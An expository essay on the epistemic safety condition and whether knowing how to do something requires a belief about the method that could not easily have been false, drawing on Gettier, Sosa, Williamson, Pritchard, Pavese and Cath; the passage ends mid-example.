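# Safety as a condition on know-how and on beliefs that guide action

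## Knowing that, knowing how, and luck

A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, given how its holder came by it. Philosophers who study knowledge use this idea to explain why a belief that is true by luck falls short of knowledge. The idea applies to beliefs about plain facts, such as which city a friend is in, and also to the beliefs about methods that guide everyday action, such as the belief that turning a light bulb to the left will unscrew it. Philosophers disagree over whether someone knows how to do something if their belief about the method is true only by luck.

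A guest in a rented cottage finds that the boiler has gone out. The panel has a dial and two buttons, the manual is missing, and she has never handled a boiler of this kind. She decides, for no good reason, that holding down the left button with the dial at zero will light it. She tries this and gets hot water. Many people will hesitate to say that she knew how to light the boiler as she reached for the button. It also seems that she could not have relied on her belief if a wrong attempt would have locked the boiler for the night, since on another whim she would have chosen the right-hand button just as confidently. By the next evening she has seen the method work, and both judgments change, although the boiler is the same and her belief was true all along.

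### Why good reasons are not enough

A similar puzzle about factual knowledge is much older. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*, a card player named Dylan believes that the top card of a shuffled 32-card deck is the jack of hearts, because he is fond of jacks. He turns out to be right, but he had one chance in 32 and clearly did not know what the card was.

Before 1963 most epistemologists thought that knowledge was true belief held for good reasons, so they would have said that Dylan lacked justification. On the usual version of this account, the reasons had to make the belief very probable but didn't have to guarantee its truth. Hardly any belief about the world comes with a guarantee, so requiring one would leave people knowing next to nothing.

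Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples in 1963. In one, Smith has excellent evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Jones has owned one for as long as Smith can remember, and he gave her a lift in one that morning. Smith deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though she has no idea where Brown is. In fact, Jones has sold the Ford and is driving a rental, and Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and her reasons are good, yet almost every epistemologist who has considered the case denies that she knows it.

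Ruling out beliefs that depend on a falsehood excludes Smith's, which depends on Jones still owning a Ford, but it doesn't exclude every belief that is true by luck. In a case from Brian Skyrms, Pete knows that matches of a certain brand have always lit when struck, and he concludes that the one in his hand will light too. This match is the first defective one ever made, and friction cannot ignite it. It lights only because a freak burst of radiation ignites it just as he strikes, so Pete is right by luck even though all his evidence is true.

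Smith and Pete could both easily have been wrong. Brown might have taken a later flight, or the radiation might have arrived a second late. Situations like these, which differ little from the actual one and could easily have happened, are close cases. Safety tests a belief against close cases. In *Knowledge-How and Epistemic Luck*, Carter and Pritchard put it roughly as the condition that someone who knows could not easily have been wrong. They describe a person who sees a sheep-like shape in a field and concludes that there is a sheep there. The shape is a big hairy dog, but a real sheep is standing out of sight behind it. If that sheep had wandered into another field, the person would have formed the same belief from the same glance, and it would have been false.

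The test ignores remote possibilities. Once the dealer has turned the card over, Dylan can see the jack of hearts. A demon might in principle be making him hallucinate it, but that situation is so unlike the actual one that he still counts as now knowing what the card is. Safety therefore allows knowledge based on fallible evidence. But safety is not enough for knowledge. If Brown never left Barcelona, Smith's belief could not easily have been false, and she still would not know.

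The boiler would have worked the same way whatever the guest had guessed, so the belief she actually held would still have been true. In the close cases where she goes wrong, the same sort of guess leads her to a different, false belief about the other button. A precise version of the safety condition has to specify whether that error counts against her.

### The clown and the clumsy man

The modern debate about know-how starts from *The Concept of Mind*, in which Ryle (1949) compares a clown with a clumsy man. Their trips and tumbles may look exactly alike. But the clown trips on purpose, after much rehearsal, where the children can see him, and taking care not to hurt himself. The audience admires his skill. Ryle asks what this skill adds to the visible fall. He thinks it is a disposition rather than a second, hidden performance in the clown's head, and that a disposition is not an event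 anybody could witness, inside the head or out.

Ryle attacks what he calls the intellectualist legend, the view that a person acts intelligently only by first considering a proposition about what to do. On this view, a chef must recite the recipe to himself before he can cook. Ryle objects that considering a proposition is itself something people do well or badly. If doing it well required a prior act of considering, that act would require another before it, and nobody could ever begin.

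Anti-intellectualism is the view that know-how rests on an ability or disposition, not on an attitude to a proposition. It was the orthodox view for decades and was usually attributed to Ryle, although Cath (2019) cautions in *Knowing How* that the relation between this "Rylean" view and Ryle's own is far from straightforward.

Intellectualism is the view that know-how is, or rests on, an attitude to a proposition, usually knowledge. In *Knowing How*, Stanley and Williamson (2001) revived it by claiming that knowledge-how is a kind of knowledge-that. On their account, to know how to ride a bicycle is to know, of some way of riding, that it is a way for oneself to ride. They argued partly from grammar. "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" has the same structure as "Hannah knows where to find a nickel", which is true when Hannah knows a fact that answers the question of where to find one.

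Revisionary intellectualism, which Cath has defended, holds that know-how is a true belief about a method, but that this belief need not amount to knowledge. Cath was motivated by cases of lucky learning, such as one in which a man learns to change a light bulb from a manual that is correct only because of a printer's error.

Intellectualists answer the regress by accepting that intelligent action draws on knowledge but denying that drawing on it has to be a further intelligent act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* cites Carl Ginet's example of a person who leaves a room by turning the knob and pushing the door. She acts on her knowledge that this opens the door, without putting any such thought into words. Ryle's defenders reply that picking out the right piece of knowledge for the occasion can itself be clever or stupid.

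The choice between these views affects whether know-how requires a safe belief. If know-how is knowledge, and knowledge has to be safe, then know-how requires a safe belief. Cath's revision blocks that inference, so anyone who accepts the revision and still wants a safety condition needs another argument for it. On a purely Rylean view, there may be no belief to test for safety, and only the ability could be fragile.

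### The belief about a method

The belief intellectualists have in mind is a means-end belief about a particular method, namely that it is a way for me to reach the goal. The words "for me" matter because a ski instructor may know how a stunt can be done without knowing how to do it herself.

One reason to think that know-how involves such a belief comes from a case by Katherine Hawley. Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks that smoking will do it. Joe does not mind smoke, but whenever Susie smokes she taps on her cigarette packet, and the tapping annoys him. She therefore succeeds every time she tries. Even so, it seems wrong to say that she knows how to annoy him, and most writers on both sides of the debate agree that she does not annoy him intentionally. Pavese, in *Know-How, Action, and Luck*, concludes that Susie lacks a true belief about how to annoy Joe, though she has many false ones.

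Pavese also argues from teaching. When a tennis coach tells a pupil that she is holding the racket wrongly and the pupil improves, the natural explanation is that the pupil had a belief about how to hold the racket and corrected it. If know-how involved no standing belief, it would be hard to explain what the coach's words had changed.

A means-end belief is still not sufficient for know-how. A swimming teacher can point to someone in the pool and say truly, "That is a way in which you could swim too", and a pupil who believes it may still be unable to swim. Some intellectualists answer that the pupil must also grasp the method in a distinctively practical way, an idea that their critics find obscure. A safety condition on know-how needs only the weaker claim that know-how requires the belief, whatever else it requires, so it does not depend on how that dispute is settled.

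Pavese reads "is a way" to reach a goal as "is sufficiently likely to succeed", where what counts as sufficient varies with the task and the circumstances. A batter who connects once in twenty attempts can therefore still have a true belief about how to bat. The belief cannot be the stronger one that one will succeed, because people do things intentionally while doubting that they will succeed. It also cannot be that the method works in most cases, because Babe Ruth knew how to hit a home run and failed on most attempts.

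This reading separates the truth of the belief from the success of the action. When Ruth struck out, his belief about his swing did not become false, because it was about his chance of success, which had not changed. So a belief about a method can be safe even if the method often fails. But Pavese gives no general rule for setting the threshold. For a borderline method, whether the belief is true, and so whether it is safe, depends on where the threshold is set.

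The belief also has to be modest in another respect, or skilled people won't have it. Ball players about to make a catch flick their eyes ahead of the ball, yet they believe that they track it the whole time. Michael Brownstein and Eliot Michaelson use this finding to argue that know-how does not require belief. Pavese replies that a person can have a false belief about one part of a method and a true belief about the method as a whole. This reply is plausible if believing something largely consists in being disposed to act as though it were true, but much less plausible if a believer has to be able to acknowledge what she believes.

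### Acting without the belief

Kieran Setiya gives the hardest case for any belief requirement. Mary's arm was paralysed for some time. It has healed, but she does not believe that it has, so she does not believe that she can clench her fist. She intends to clench it anyway, and it closes. Setiya holds that she clenched it intentionally. Clenching a fist is a basic action, one that a person performs without doing anything else as a means to it, and it is hard to deny that someone who intentionally performs a basic action knows how to perform it. So Mary knows how to clench her fist without believing that she can.

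Pavese grants the link between intentional basic action and know-how, but denies that Mary's clench was intentional. Mary meant to clench her fist, and the intention caused the movement in the normal way, but Pavese argues that this is not enough to make the clench intentional. Consider Fred, who knows that a nuclear reactor will explode unless he enters a certain ten-digit code. He guesses the code and prevents the explosion. He meant to do this, and no strange chain of causes intervened, yet his success seems too much of a coincidence to count as intentional. Similarly, no one wins a fair lottery intentionally.

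Setiya does not share this verdict on Fred. Even if one accepts it, the comparison with Mary is imperfect. Fred was lucky to choose the right code out of ten billion. Mary had no method to choose, and since her arm has healed, her fist would presumably close if she tried again. Her ability therefore looks robust, though her opinion of it is mistaken.

Pavese's other argument is stronger. She says that basic actions are the ones from which a person can build plans. Someone who has considered whether she can close her fist by intending to, and does not believe she can, is in no position to plan to close it twice in a row. So if intentional action is closely tied to planning, Mary's clench is not intentional. This will not persuade a reader who thinks that people can act intentionally without being able to plan on doing so, and Setiya's case is itself a reason to think they can.

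According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pavese has since offered a different answer. Mary may lack an outright belief that she will succeed but still have a high enough credence (degree of confidence), and such a credence can amount to knowledge. This may save the link between know-how and knowledge, but it complicates the safety condition. A credence is not true or false in the way a belief is, so the test "could it easily have been false?" would need restating before it applied to Mary's credence.

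Setiya's case is strongest for actions that involve no further means. But lighting a boiler or changing a bulb involves a method, which a person can be right or wrong about. A philosopher could therefore agree with Setiya about clenching a fist and still accept that the guest in the cottage needed a true belief about the buttons.

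## How the safety condition is formulated

Whether the guest's belief about the boiler was safe depends on which version of safety we use. Every version concerns close cases in which the person holds the belief on the same basis, meaning the way she formed it or now sustains it. Philosophers disagree about how many of these cases the belief must be true in, what makes a case close, how finely to describe the basis, and whether other beliefs she might have formed also count.

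A belief can be safe even if there are close cases in which the person doesn't form it. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, someone sees a car coming down the road and believes that a car is approaching. She might easily have turned to watch a squirrel and formed no belief about the car, but that doesn't make her actual belief unsafe.

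### Safety and sensitivity

Safety replaced an older condition, sensitivity, which Robert Nozick made famous in 1981. A belief is sensitive if the person would not hold it were it false. In 1999 Ernest Sosa turned this around and called a belief safe if the person would not hold it without its being true. Write B(p) for "she believes that p", and read the arrow □→ as "if this were so, that would be so". The two conditions are then:

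- Sensitivity: not-p □→ not-B(p)
- Safety: B(p) □→ p

These claims are not equivalent, even though one looks like the other in reverse. In elementary logic, "if A then B" is equivalent to "if not B then not A", but conditionals about what would happen do not reverse in this way. In David Lewis's example, Boris stayed away from a party only because Olga was going. It is true that if Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone, but false that if Olga had not gone, Boris would still have stayed away.

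To test whether a belief is sensitive, one considers the nearest case in which it is false, however remote, and asks whether the person still holds it. To test whether it is safe, one asks only whether the person would hold it falsely in any close case. An example is the belief that one is not a brain in a vat, fed with illusions. The nearest case in which this belief is false is very remote, but one would still hold it there, so it is insensitive. It is nevertheless safe, because no close case contains such a vat.

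A belief can also be sensitive without being safe. In an example from Alvin Goldman, a woman takes her temperature with an unreliable thermometer, which happens to give the correct reading of 38°C. Her belief is sensitive because in the nearest case in which her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it. But the belief is unsafe because in another close case she forms a false belief from the thermometer's reading.

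Sensitivity lost favour mainly because of what it implies about brains in vats. Nozick had to say that a person can know that she has hands, know that having hands rules out her being a handless brain in a vat, and still not know that she isn't one. Safety avoids this result, because if she has hands in every close case in which she believes she does, she isn't a handless brain in any of those cases.

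On Lewis's account, a conditional is true if its second part holds in the nearest case in which its first part holds. Applied to the safety conditional, this would make every true belief safe, because the nearest case in which the person holds the belief is the actual one, where it is true. Sosa, like Nozick before him, therefore reads the conditional as covering a range of close cases.

### All close cases, most of them, or the relevant ones

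Strong safety requires truth in all the close cases in which the person holds the belief on the same basis. Sosa's condition is an example. Weak safety requires truth in most of them, or in a sufficient share. Duncan Pritchard once required truth only in "most near-by possible worlds", but later required it in most close cases and in all of the very closest. Another version requires truth in all the relevant close cases, so a belief can still be safe if it is false in a close case that there is a reason to disregard.

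Timothy Williamson's condition is strong as stated, since he allows no false belief in any similar case. In practice, it works more like the relevant-case version. He holds that we cannot decide whether a case is similar enough to matter without drawing on our judgment about whether the person knows.

Suppose a traveller correctly believes that the last bus leaves at 10:40 because she read it on the board at the stop. Suppose also, for simplicity, that there are exactly 100 close cases in which she forms this belief from reading the board. In 97 it is true. In the other three, the company has moved the bus to 10:30 and nobody has changed the board. Her belief fails strong safety. It passes weak safety with a threshold of 95%, but not with one of 98%. It passes the relevant-case version only if something justifies setting the three failures aside, for instance that reading an outdated board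 is a different basis from reading a current one. That justification seems weak if the company is known for leaving old notices up. On Pritchard's mixed version, the verdict also depends on how close the failures are. The belief is unsafe if one of them is very close, as it would be if the company nearly moved the bus this morning, but safe if all three lie at the outer edge of the close cases.

Lotteries are a problem for weak safety. Someone with one ticket in a million believes that it will lose, and this belief is true in 999,999 of the million possible draws. Yet most philosophers deny that she knows it before she hears the result. Pritchard's mixture can explain this because the case in which she wins is very close, since only a few numbered balls would have to fall differently.

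Two beliefs can also each be weakly safe when their conjunction is not. If the traveller has a second belief that is false in three of the same 100 cases, and the failures don't overlap, then both beliefs are true together in only 94, so each meets a 95% threshold but their conjunction does not. Williamson argues that the everyday notion of safety works differently. If a sniper hits a man, the man was not safe from snipers, however unlikely the shot. And if he was safe from each sniper in town, he was safe from all of them. Both inferences are valid if "safe" means "at no risk", but neither is valid if it means "at small risk", because unlikely things happen and small risks add up.

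Almost any prediction has some chance of being false. If safety demands no risk, and every possibility with a non-zero chance counts as close, then nobody knows anything about the future. Williamson replies that closeness does not correspond to chance, and he accepts some odd consequences. Suppose we give the name "Lucky" to whichever lottery ticket will in fact win. On his view, we can know in advance that Lucky will win, although its chance is as small as any other ticket's. A reader who finds this hard to believe has some reason to doubt that safety is so separate from probability.

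Means-end beliefs suffer less from this problem than predictions do, since on Pavese's reading a freak failure does not make them false.

### Holding the basis fixed

Nozick saw that a condition of this sort must cover only cases in which the person forms the belief in the way she actually did. In his example, a grandmother sees that her grandson is well. Had he been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her that he was fine, and she would have believed them. She clearly knows that he is well, because she is looking at him, so the condition must exclude the cases in which she relies on her relatives.

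It is harder to decide how finely to describe the way a belief is formed. *Global Safety* (Hirvelä 2019) adapts a case from Goldman in which Tom feels feverish and picks a thermometer at random from a box. It correctly shows 38.2°C, but every other thermometer in the box is broken. Tom's belief about his temperature is safe if its basis is described as reading this particular thermometer, but unsafe if the basis is described as reading a thermometer from the box. Hirvelä thinks Tom clearly does not know his temperature, which favours the broader description.

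Other cases support a narrower description of the basis. Someone standing at a desk sees a pencil and surely knows that it is there. As she backs away, the pencil shrinks to a blur, until she is only guessing. If her basis is simply looking, her guesses from across the room count against the safety of the belief she formed at the desk. But a description can also be too narrow. If the basis includes every circumstance that made the belief true, then every true belief is safe. There is no rule for choosing between these descriptions, and epistemologists call this the generality problem.

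Williamson draws very fine distinctions between bases and lets them include facts that the believer cannot detect. For him, seeing a dachshund is a different basis from seeing a wolf. Inferring that someone is married from her ring is a different basis if she wears it reliably than if she doesn't. Nozick had required that people be able to tell their own methods apart. Pritchard rejects this requirement because people are often wrong about which method they are using, and the test should apply to the one they did use. That seems right, but it means a philosopher can usually answer an apparent counterexample to safety by redescribing the basis.

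### Margins for error

Williamson's margin-for-error principle is based on the limits of our powers of discrimination. A woman looks at a distant tree and believes that it is 220 inches tall, which is exactly right. She cannot tell 220 inches from 221 by eye, so she could easily have held the same belief about a slightly taller tree. She therefore doesn't know that the tree is 220 inches tall, but she may know something vaguer. If her estimates can be out by as much as 20 inches, she can know that the tree is over 190 inches tall, because this would still be true if it were 20 inches shorter. She cannot know that it is over 215 inches tall, even though it is.

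In general, if someone knows in a given case that a condition holds, it also holds in every sufficiently similar, or close, case. Taken at face value, this principle is stronger than safety, which ignores close cases in which the person lacks the belief. Williamson removes this difference by holding that when someone knows something on a certain basis, cases in which she does not believe it on that basis are not close.

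The principle applies directly to beliefs about methods, which vary widely in precision. A cook can easily have a safe belief that boiling an egg for about six minutes leaves the yolk soft. But if she believes that the yolk begins to set at six minutes and ten seconds, and happens to be right, a slightly larger egg would have made her wrong. A safety condition on know-how would therefore favour beliefs that allow some margin for error, which are also the beliefs people mostly need.

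### Normality in place of closeness

Several recent writers, among them Robert Stalnaker, Daniel Greco, and Bob Beddor with Carlotta Pavese, compare cases by how normal they are. Dutant and Rosenkranz (2024) explain in *Safety's coordination problems* that if one case is similar to another, the other is similar to it, whereas one case can be more normal than another. On a simple normality view, a belief amounts to knowledge only if it is true in the cases at least as normal as the actual one. The case of a brain in a vat is then irrelevant to whether someone with hands in ordinary surroundings has knowledge, because it is less normal than hers, but her case is relevant to whether the brain in a vat has knowledge. A theory based on similarity must make either each case relevant to the other or neither.

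Dutant and Rosenkranz think that symmetry creates a serious problem. Suppose someone believes that a building is a barn and that it has a door, and concludes that it is a barn with a door. In a close case, she mistakes a fake barn for a real one but doesn't form the combined belief. Her belief that the building is a barn is then unsafe, while her belief that it is a barn with a door may be safe, since she has no false belief of that kind in a close case. If knowledge is simply safe belief, she could know that the building is a barn with a door without knowing that it is a barn. She could then infer that it is a barn from what she knows, and come to know it without gaining any evidence.

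To prevent this, each relevant belief in a premise needs a matching belief in the conclusion, held in the same case, that entails it. Dutant and Rosenkranz argue that similarity cannot guarantee the match. They add that giving up symmetry does not guarantee it either, so they do not claim to have shown that normality succeeds. They argue against the view that knowledge just is safe belief. Someone who claims only that knowledge must be safe can add another condition to block the inference.

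For the traveller at the bus stop, a normality theorist would ask whether an outdated board is less normal than a current one. In most towns it probably is, so the three failures no longer count against the traveller's belief. But the belief meets the condition only because "normal" has replaced "close". "Normal" is no easier to define, and a mistake can be rare without being abnormal.

### Beliefs that could not have been false

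Some lucky guesses satisfy every version of the safety condition described so far. One way to sort a list of numbers is to go through it, swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order, and to repeat this until a complete pass produces no swaps. This procedure provably sorts every finite list. Suppose a student has to choose between it and a rival that stops after one pass. She tosses a coin and believes that the repeated version is correct. Her belief is only a guess, but it is trivially safe because there is no possible case in which it is false. Requiring sensitivity doesn't solve the problem, because sensitivity depends on the nearest case in which the claim is false, and there is no such case.

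Means-end beliefs can also face this problem, even though it is not a mathematical fact that the procedure is a way for this student to sort a list. The problem arises for any belief that is true throughout the close cases. Hirvelä takes an example from John Greco. Fred is colour-blind and believes that the frog in front of him is green. Every frog in the region is green for evolutionary reasons, and no other frog could easily have got there. His belief is therefore true in every close case, but he still does not know the frog's colour. The guest's belief about the left button likewise passes the test without being knowledge.

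Pritchard repairs the condition by also counting the other beliefs that the same basis could have produced. On this globalized version of safety, a belief is safe only if the person's basis would not easily have led her to *any* false belief. The student's belief is unsafe because her coin could have landed the other way and led her to trust the one-pass procedure. The guest's belief is also unsafe, because she could have been wrong about the right-hand button.

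Hirvelä accepts the idea but argues that Pritchard describes bases too narrowly to carry it out. For example, Sofia points at a real apple in a bowl where all the other fruit is plastic, but realistic enough to fool anyone, and believes that it is an apple. If her basis is that she is looking at something apple-like, she could not easily have gone wrong. But she might just as easily have pointed at a plastic pear and falsely believed that it was a pear. Williamson's global version counts beliefs in "close" propositions held on close bases. Hirvelä tries several meanings of "close" and finds none that makes a false sum close to a true one without causing problems elsewhere. He proposes counting the beliefs that the same reliable competence could have produced within the same subject of inquiry.

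In *Knowledge, Safety, and Questions*, Ball (2016) offers the simpler rule that a belief is safe if the person could not easily have believed a false answer to the same question. This rule suits means-end beliefs well because they all answer a question of the form "How can I do this?", so the rival answers are easy to identify.

The rule still leaves room for dispute about what the question was, so the generality problem returns for questions. In a case by Sven Bernecker, Mia asks a customer in a soccer bar about the result of a match, and he correctly tells her that it was a tie. The regulars are reliable about who won but often wrong about scores, and this man could easily have given her a score instead. Mia seems to know that the match was a tie. Her belief is safe if her question was "Who won?" but unsafe if it was "What was the result?", because a wrong score would have been a false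 answer to the second question.

Zhao, in *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety*, tries to show that no choice of relevant beliefs will do. He compares two cases:

- Roger asks his friend Novak, who works for MI6, whether the agency keeps brains in vats. Novak is reliable about everything else, but he wrongly believes that it does. He wants to hide this, so he lies and says that it doesn't. Roger ends up with a true belief because a lie happened to cancel out a mistake.
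- Stella, a teacher, rejects evolution on religious grounds. She teaches it from well-researched notes, and her school obliges her to say that she believes it. Her pupils come to know that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*.

No close case contains brains in vats, and Novak is reliable on other topics, so Roger's belief looks safe even on the global test. It is unsafe only if we count another belief he might easily have formed, that Novak believes what he says. But the pupils might just as easily have formed the same false belief about Stella. If such beliefs count, the pupils do not know about human evolution, but if we exclude these beliefs, Roger's belief is safe and safety cannot explain why he is ignorant.

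This is a serious problem for a philosopher who wants safety to exclude every kind of luck that is incompatible with knowledge. But one who claims only that knowledge requires safety can ignore beliefs about the speaker, count both beliefs as safe, and explain Roger's ignorance in another way. The question of whether know-how requires a safe belief is likewise only about whether safety is necessary. Bernecker's example is a greater threat to such a requirement, since Mia seems to know something that a global test may count as unsafe.

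### Alleged knowledge without safety

Other philosophers have argued against the requirement with cases in which someone seems to know something despite narrowly escaping error. Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh describe a man drinking a glass of pure water and believing that it is pure. The woman beside him has just won the lottery. If she had lost, she would have slipped a tasteless toxin into his glass, and he would have falsely believed that the water was pure. Neta and Rohrbaugh judge that he knows his water is pure.

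In Juan Comesaña's case, Andy is giving a Halloween party at a house that is hard to find, so he has Judy stand at a crossroads and send guests down the left-hand road. Andy does not want Michael to come, so if Judy sees Michael, she is to give him the same directions and then phone Andy, who will move the party to a house on the right-hand road. One guest seriously considers dressing up as Michael but decides against it at the last moment, and Judy tells him to go left. He seems to know where the party is, although he could easily have formed the same belief from her directions and been wrong.

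Bogardus (2012), in *Knowledge Under Threat*, replies that safety depends on the risk at the time when the person forms the belief, and that both men were in danger only before then. Someone who finds a gas mask just as poison gas seeps under the door was in danger a moment ago and is now safe. Likewise, once the guest has decided against the disguise, Judy's directions will not mislead him, and once the woman has won the lottery, nobody will tamper with the water.

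The chapter *Safety*, in *Basic Knowledge and Conditions on Knowledge*, defends the requirement differently. It holds that the guest's decision secures the truth of his belief, because having decided, he would not easily have turned up in disguise. If he had tossed a coin over the costume, according to the chapter, his belief would be unsafe and he would not know. Bogardus's reasoning points the other way, since a coin that has already landed is no more of a threat than a lottery already drawn. Bogardus seems to be right, because Judy's directions are equally good whichever way the guest made up his mind.

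After defending safety against these examples, Bogardus offers his own. The world's most accurate clock hangs in an office, and a radioactive isotope near it will decay at any moment and freeze the clock at 8:22. A woman who works there always arrives between 8:20 and 8:25. Today she comes in at 8:22, while the clock is still running perfectly, reads it and forms a true belief about the time. In this example, the danger is present when she reads the clock. In many close cases the clock has already frozen and she reads it a minute too early or too late. Bogardus thinks she still knows the time, because the threat has not yet affected the clock.

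Pritchard answers that the woman's basis is reading a working clock, and that she would not go wrong on this basis. Hirvelä objects that, by the same reasoning, Tom, who has the one good thermometer in the box, has a safe belief about his temperature. Williamson's version avoids this problem, but Bogardus observes that no counterexample could refute it, because anyone who judges that the woman knows the time can simply conclude that the cases with the frozen clock are not similar enough to count. A normality theorist may do better, because a frozen clock is plausibly less normal than a running one, whatever is next to it.

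None of this refutes every version of safety, but it narrows the choice. Any version that one can apply without first deciding who knows will have an unwelcome result for either the clock or the thermometer, unless its defenders can explain why a clock about to fail differs from a thermometer drawn from a bad box. They could point out that the clock is a good instrument that the woman has every reason to trust, and that she did not pick it at random from among bad ones.

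### A safe belief and a safe believer

Piller, in *Beware of Safety*, thinks that epistemologists have attached safety to the wrong thing. They define it as a property of individual beliefs, whereas in ordinary life it is people who are safe, from falling bricks or from mistakes. A belief may be safely true even though the person who holds it is not safe from error.

His best example is a brother who is slow to take offence. He notices an insult only when somebody shouts obscenities in his face, so whenever he believes he has been insulted, he is right, and his belief is safe. But he takes every subtle insult to be harmless, so he is a poor judge of insults. The safety condition does not rule out this failing because it applies only to the cases in which he believes he has been insulted. Piller makes a similar point about arithmetic. A person is safe from error in mathematics because she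 is good at it, not because mathematical truths could not have been otherwise.

On Piller's account, being safe from error in a domain means being sensitive to the distinctions that matter in it. He uses "sensitive" more broadly than Nozick does, to mean that the person would not easily get it wrong, whatever the world is like, within reason.

Piller also argues that nobody has an intellectual interest in holding safe beliefs. A man who looks at his watch on his wedding day and sees that he is about to be late wants to know the time. He does not want it to be ten to nine, either actually or in close cases. This argument is weaker, because the man does not want his belief that it is ten to nine to be knowledge either, since then it would be true. Piller answers that wanting to know the time is wanting to believe the right answer, whatever it is. A defender of safety can likewise say that the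 man wants a safe belief about the time, whatever the time is.

This reply does not defeat the example of the brother, and the example also applies to methods. By the second evening, the guest in the cottage has seen the left button light the boiler, and her belief about that button is fully safe. While the old boiler is in place, someone who has merely memorised "left button, dial at zero" holds the same safe belief. But suppose the owner replaces the boiler with a similar model on which the left button does nothing. If the guest would notice the difference and look for another way to light it, she is safe from error about lighting boilers in a way that the other person is not.

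## Which part of know-how has to be robust

When the owner replaces the boiler, the guest's belief about the left button becomes false. But even with the old boiler, she might have gone without hot water because a draught blew out the flame or she let go of the button too soon, and her belief would still have been true. So at least three things can vary across the close cases: whether her belief about the method is true, whether the method works when she carries it out, and whether she carries it out correctly. A philosopher who says that know-how must be safe could mean any of these.

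### The belief, the method and the execution

Babe Ruth's belief about his swing was robust, but his method was not, since in most close cases he did not hit a home run. Pavese describes a cook, Rashid, who knows how to make all kinds of delicious dishes but occasionally makes a mistake in executing one because they are complicated. She requires the belief involved in know-how to be safe but accepts that the outcome may still be unsafe.

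Execution can also fail when a person has a good method but would not use it. *Propositional Knowledge and Know-How* (Williams 2008) describes Sybil, who has her mother's reliable cake recipe. If she tried to make a cake, though, she would mix whatever ingredients were nearest, perhaps to amuse herself, and would almost certainly fail.

Success can be robust even when the belief is false. Susie would annoy Joe every time she tried, although she is wrong about what annoys him. Success can also be robust without any belief. Cath, in *Knowing How Without Knowing That*, imagines that a clown teaches Jodie to juggle. Jodie sometimes has false memories of learning things, so she relies on a device that detects them almost without error. The next day the device wrongly flags her memory of the lesson, and she stops believing that the clown's way is a way for her to juggle. Cath judges that she still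 knows how. If he is right, she has know-how but no belief for a safety condition to apply to.

A belief can also have a precarious origin even when the method and the execution are as dependable as anyone's. For example, the man with the light-bulb manual gets his belief from instructions that are correct only because of a misprint.

The independence has limits. A single failure leaves a means-end belief true, but if the method's chance of success could easily have been far lower, the belief could easily have been false. In a case from John Gibbons, Harry plants a bomb in his uncle's house and presses the button on a remote control. A government satellite intercepts the signal and sends the uncle a warning, whose frequency happens to set off the bomb. Cath adds that the remote control was faulty and would never have worked on its own. Harry's belief that pressing the button will detonate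 the bomb, if it counts as true at all, is true only because of the satellite, so neither the belief's truth nor the method's success is robust.

The line between method and execution also depends on how we describe the method. If Rashid's method is following the recipe, his slips are bad execution. If his method is trying to follow the recipe, each slip is a case where he used the method and it failed. Williams faces the same problem with Susie, whose method could be described either as smoking or as smoking cigarettes from a packet that she taps. He suggests that we normally describe a method as the person using it would, which makes Susie's method smoking. That is a sensible default, but people often cannot describe what they do in any detail.

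### Luck before and after the belief

Philosophers who study Gettier's examples look for luck in how the person came by the belief. Cath (2014), in *Revisionary Intellectualism and Gettier*, calls this upstream luck, meaning luck that plays a crucial role in someone's acquiring a true belief, given the conditions in place beforehand. Downstream luck plays a crucial role in her succeeding, given conditions that already include her true belief about the method and perhaps her intention to act on it.

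The man with the misprinted manual had only upstream luck, because his instructions describe the standard way to change a bulb, which will work for him in a very wide range of ordinary circumstances. Harry also had downstream luck, since he needed to be lucky again after forming his belief, when he pressed the button. Cath holds that, because of this downstream luck, Harry does not know how to detonate the bomb.

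This fits Cath's analysis of know-how. The person must have a true belief, about some method, that it is a way for her to do the thing, and this belief must be able to guide her reliably in doing it, successfully and intentionally, in the circumstances in question. A belief with an absurd history can still do that. Cath calls such a belief practical knowledge, and he thinks it tolerates upstream luck but not downstream luck, the reverse of theoretical knowledge.

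Cath therefore accepts ordinary safety for know-how but rejects globalized safety. He thinks that when a person knows how to do something, what she believes about the method could not easily have been false, since otherwise the belief would be a poor guide. But he thinks she can know how to do it even if the way she formed that belief could easily have led her to a false belief about some other method.

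Cath's definition of downstream luck depends on what we hold fixed. If we hold fixed that Harry's belief is *true*, we may also have to hold fixed the satellite that makes it true, and then he needs no further luck. It seems better to hold fixed the belief itself and let the circumstances vary as they normally would. The ban on downstream luck also seems too strict. Ruth knew how to hit a home run, even though he needed some luck every time he hit one. Cath can allow for this through the circumstances to which he ties know-how, or by setting a lower standard for "reliably" when the task is harder.

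Pavese doubts that the distinction can explain what Cath wants it to explain. She takes another example from Gibbons, in which Cindy has good reason to believe that someone has rigged a lottery in her favour. The lottery is in fact fair, but she buys a ticket and wins. She has a justified true belief about how to win, yet she does not seem to win intentionally. Cath's distinction offers an explanation, since buying a ticket is a hopeless way of winning a fair lottery and Cindy needed downstream luck. Pavese replies that Cindy may have a true belief about a particular ticket. Buying a ticket that one truly believes to be the winner is a perfectly reliable way to win, so all the luck is in how she came by the belief, and her win still looks like a fluke.

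With an ordinary lottery this reply is unconvincing, because Cindy buys her ticket before the draw. If we keep her belief about ticket 407 and let the draw vary, she wins one time in a million. Her method looks perfectly reliable only if we also hold fixed that 407 wins. But suppose she buys a scratch card with the prize already printed under the foil. Nothing that happens after she picks the card can stop her from winning. Cath must then either accept that Cindy knows how to win or find a difference between Cindy's card and the misprinted manual. One possible difference is that the man can reuse what the manual taught him, whereas a scratch card pays only once.

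### When the alternatives branch off

Both kinds of luck depend on the starting point from which we imagine events going differently. A numerical example shows how much the choice of starting point matters.

Nora wants to walk to a mountain hut. A box at the trailhead holds ten route sheets, all printed in the same style, but only one is correct. She takes one without looking at the others and happens to get the correct one. Snow blocks that route on five days in 100, and it is passable on the rest. For simplicity, suppose that the wrong routes never lead to the hut and that Nora follows any sheet without a mistake.

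If we start counting before she reaches into the box, she draws the correct sheet in 10 cases out of 100 and arrives in 95% of those, so she arrives in 9.5 cases out of 100. If we start counting when she sets out, and hold fixed the correct sheet in her hand and the belief it gave her, the same walker on the same route arrives in 95 cases out of 100.

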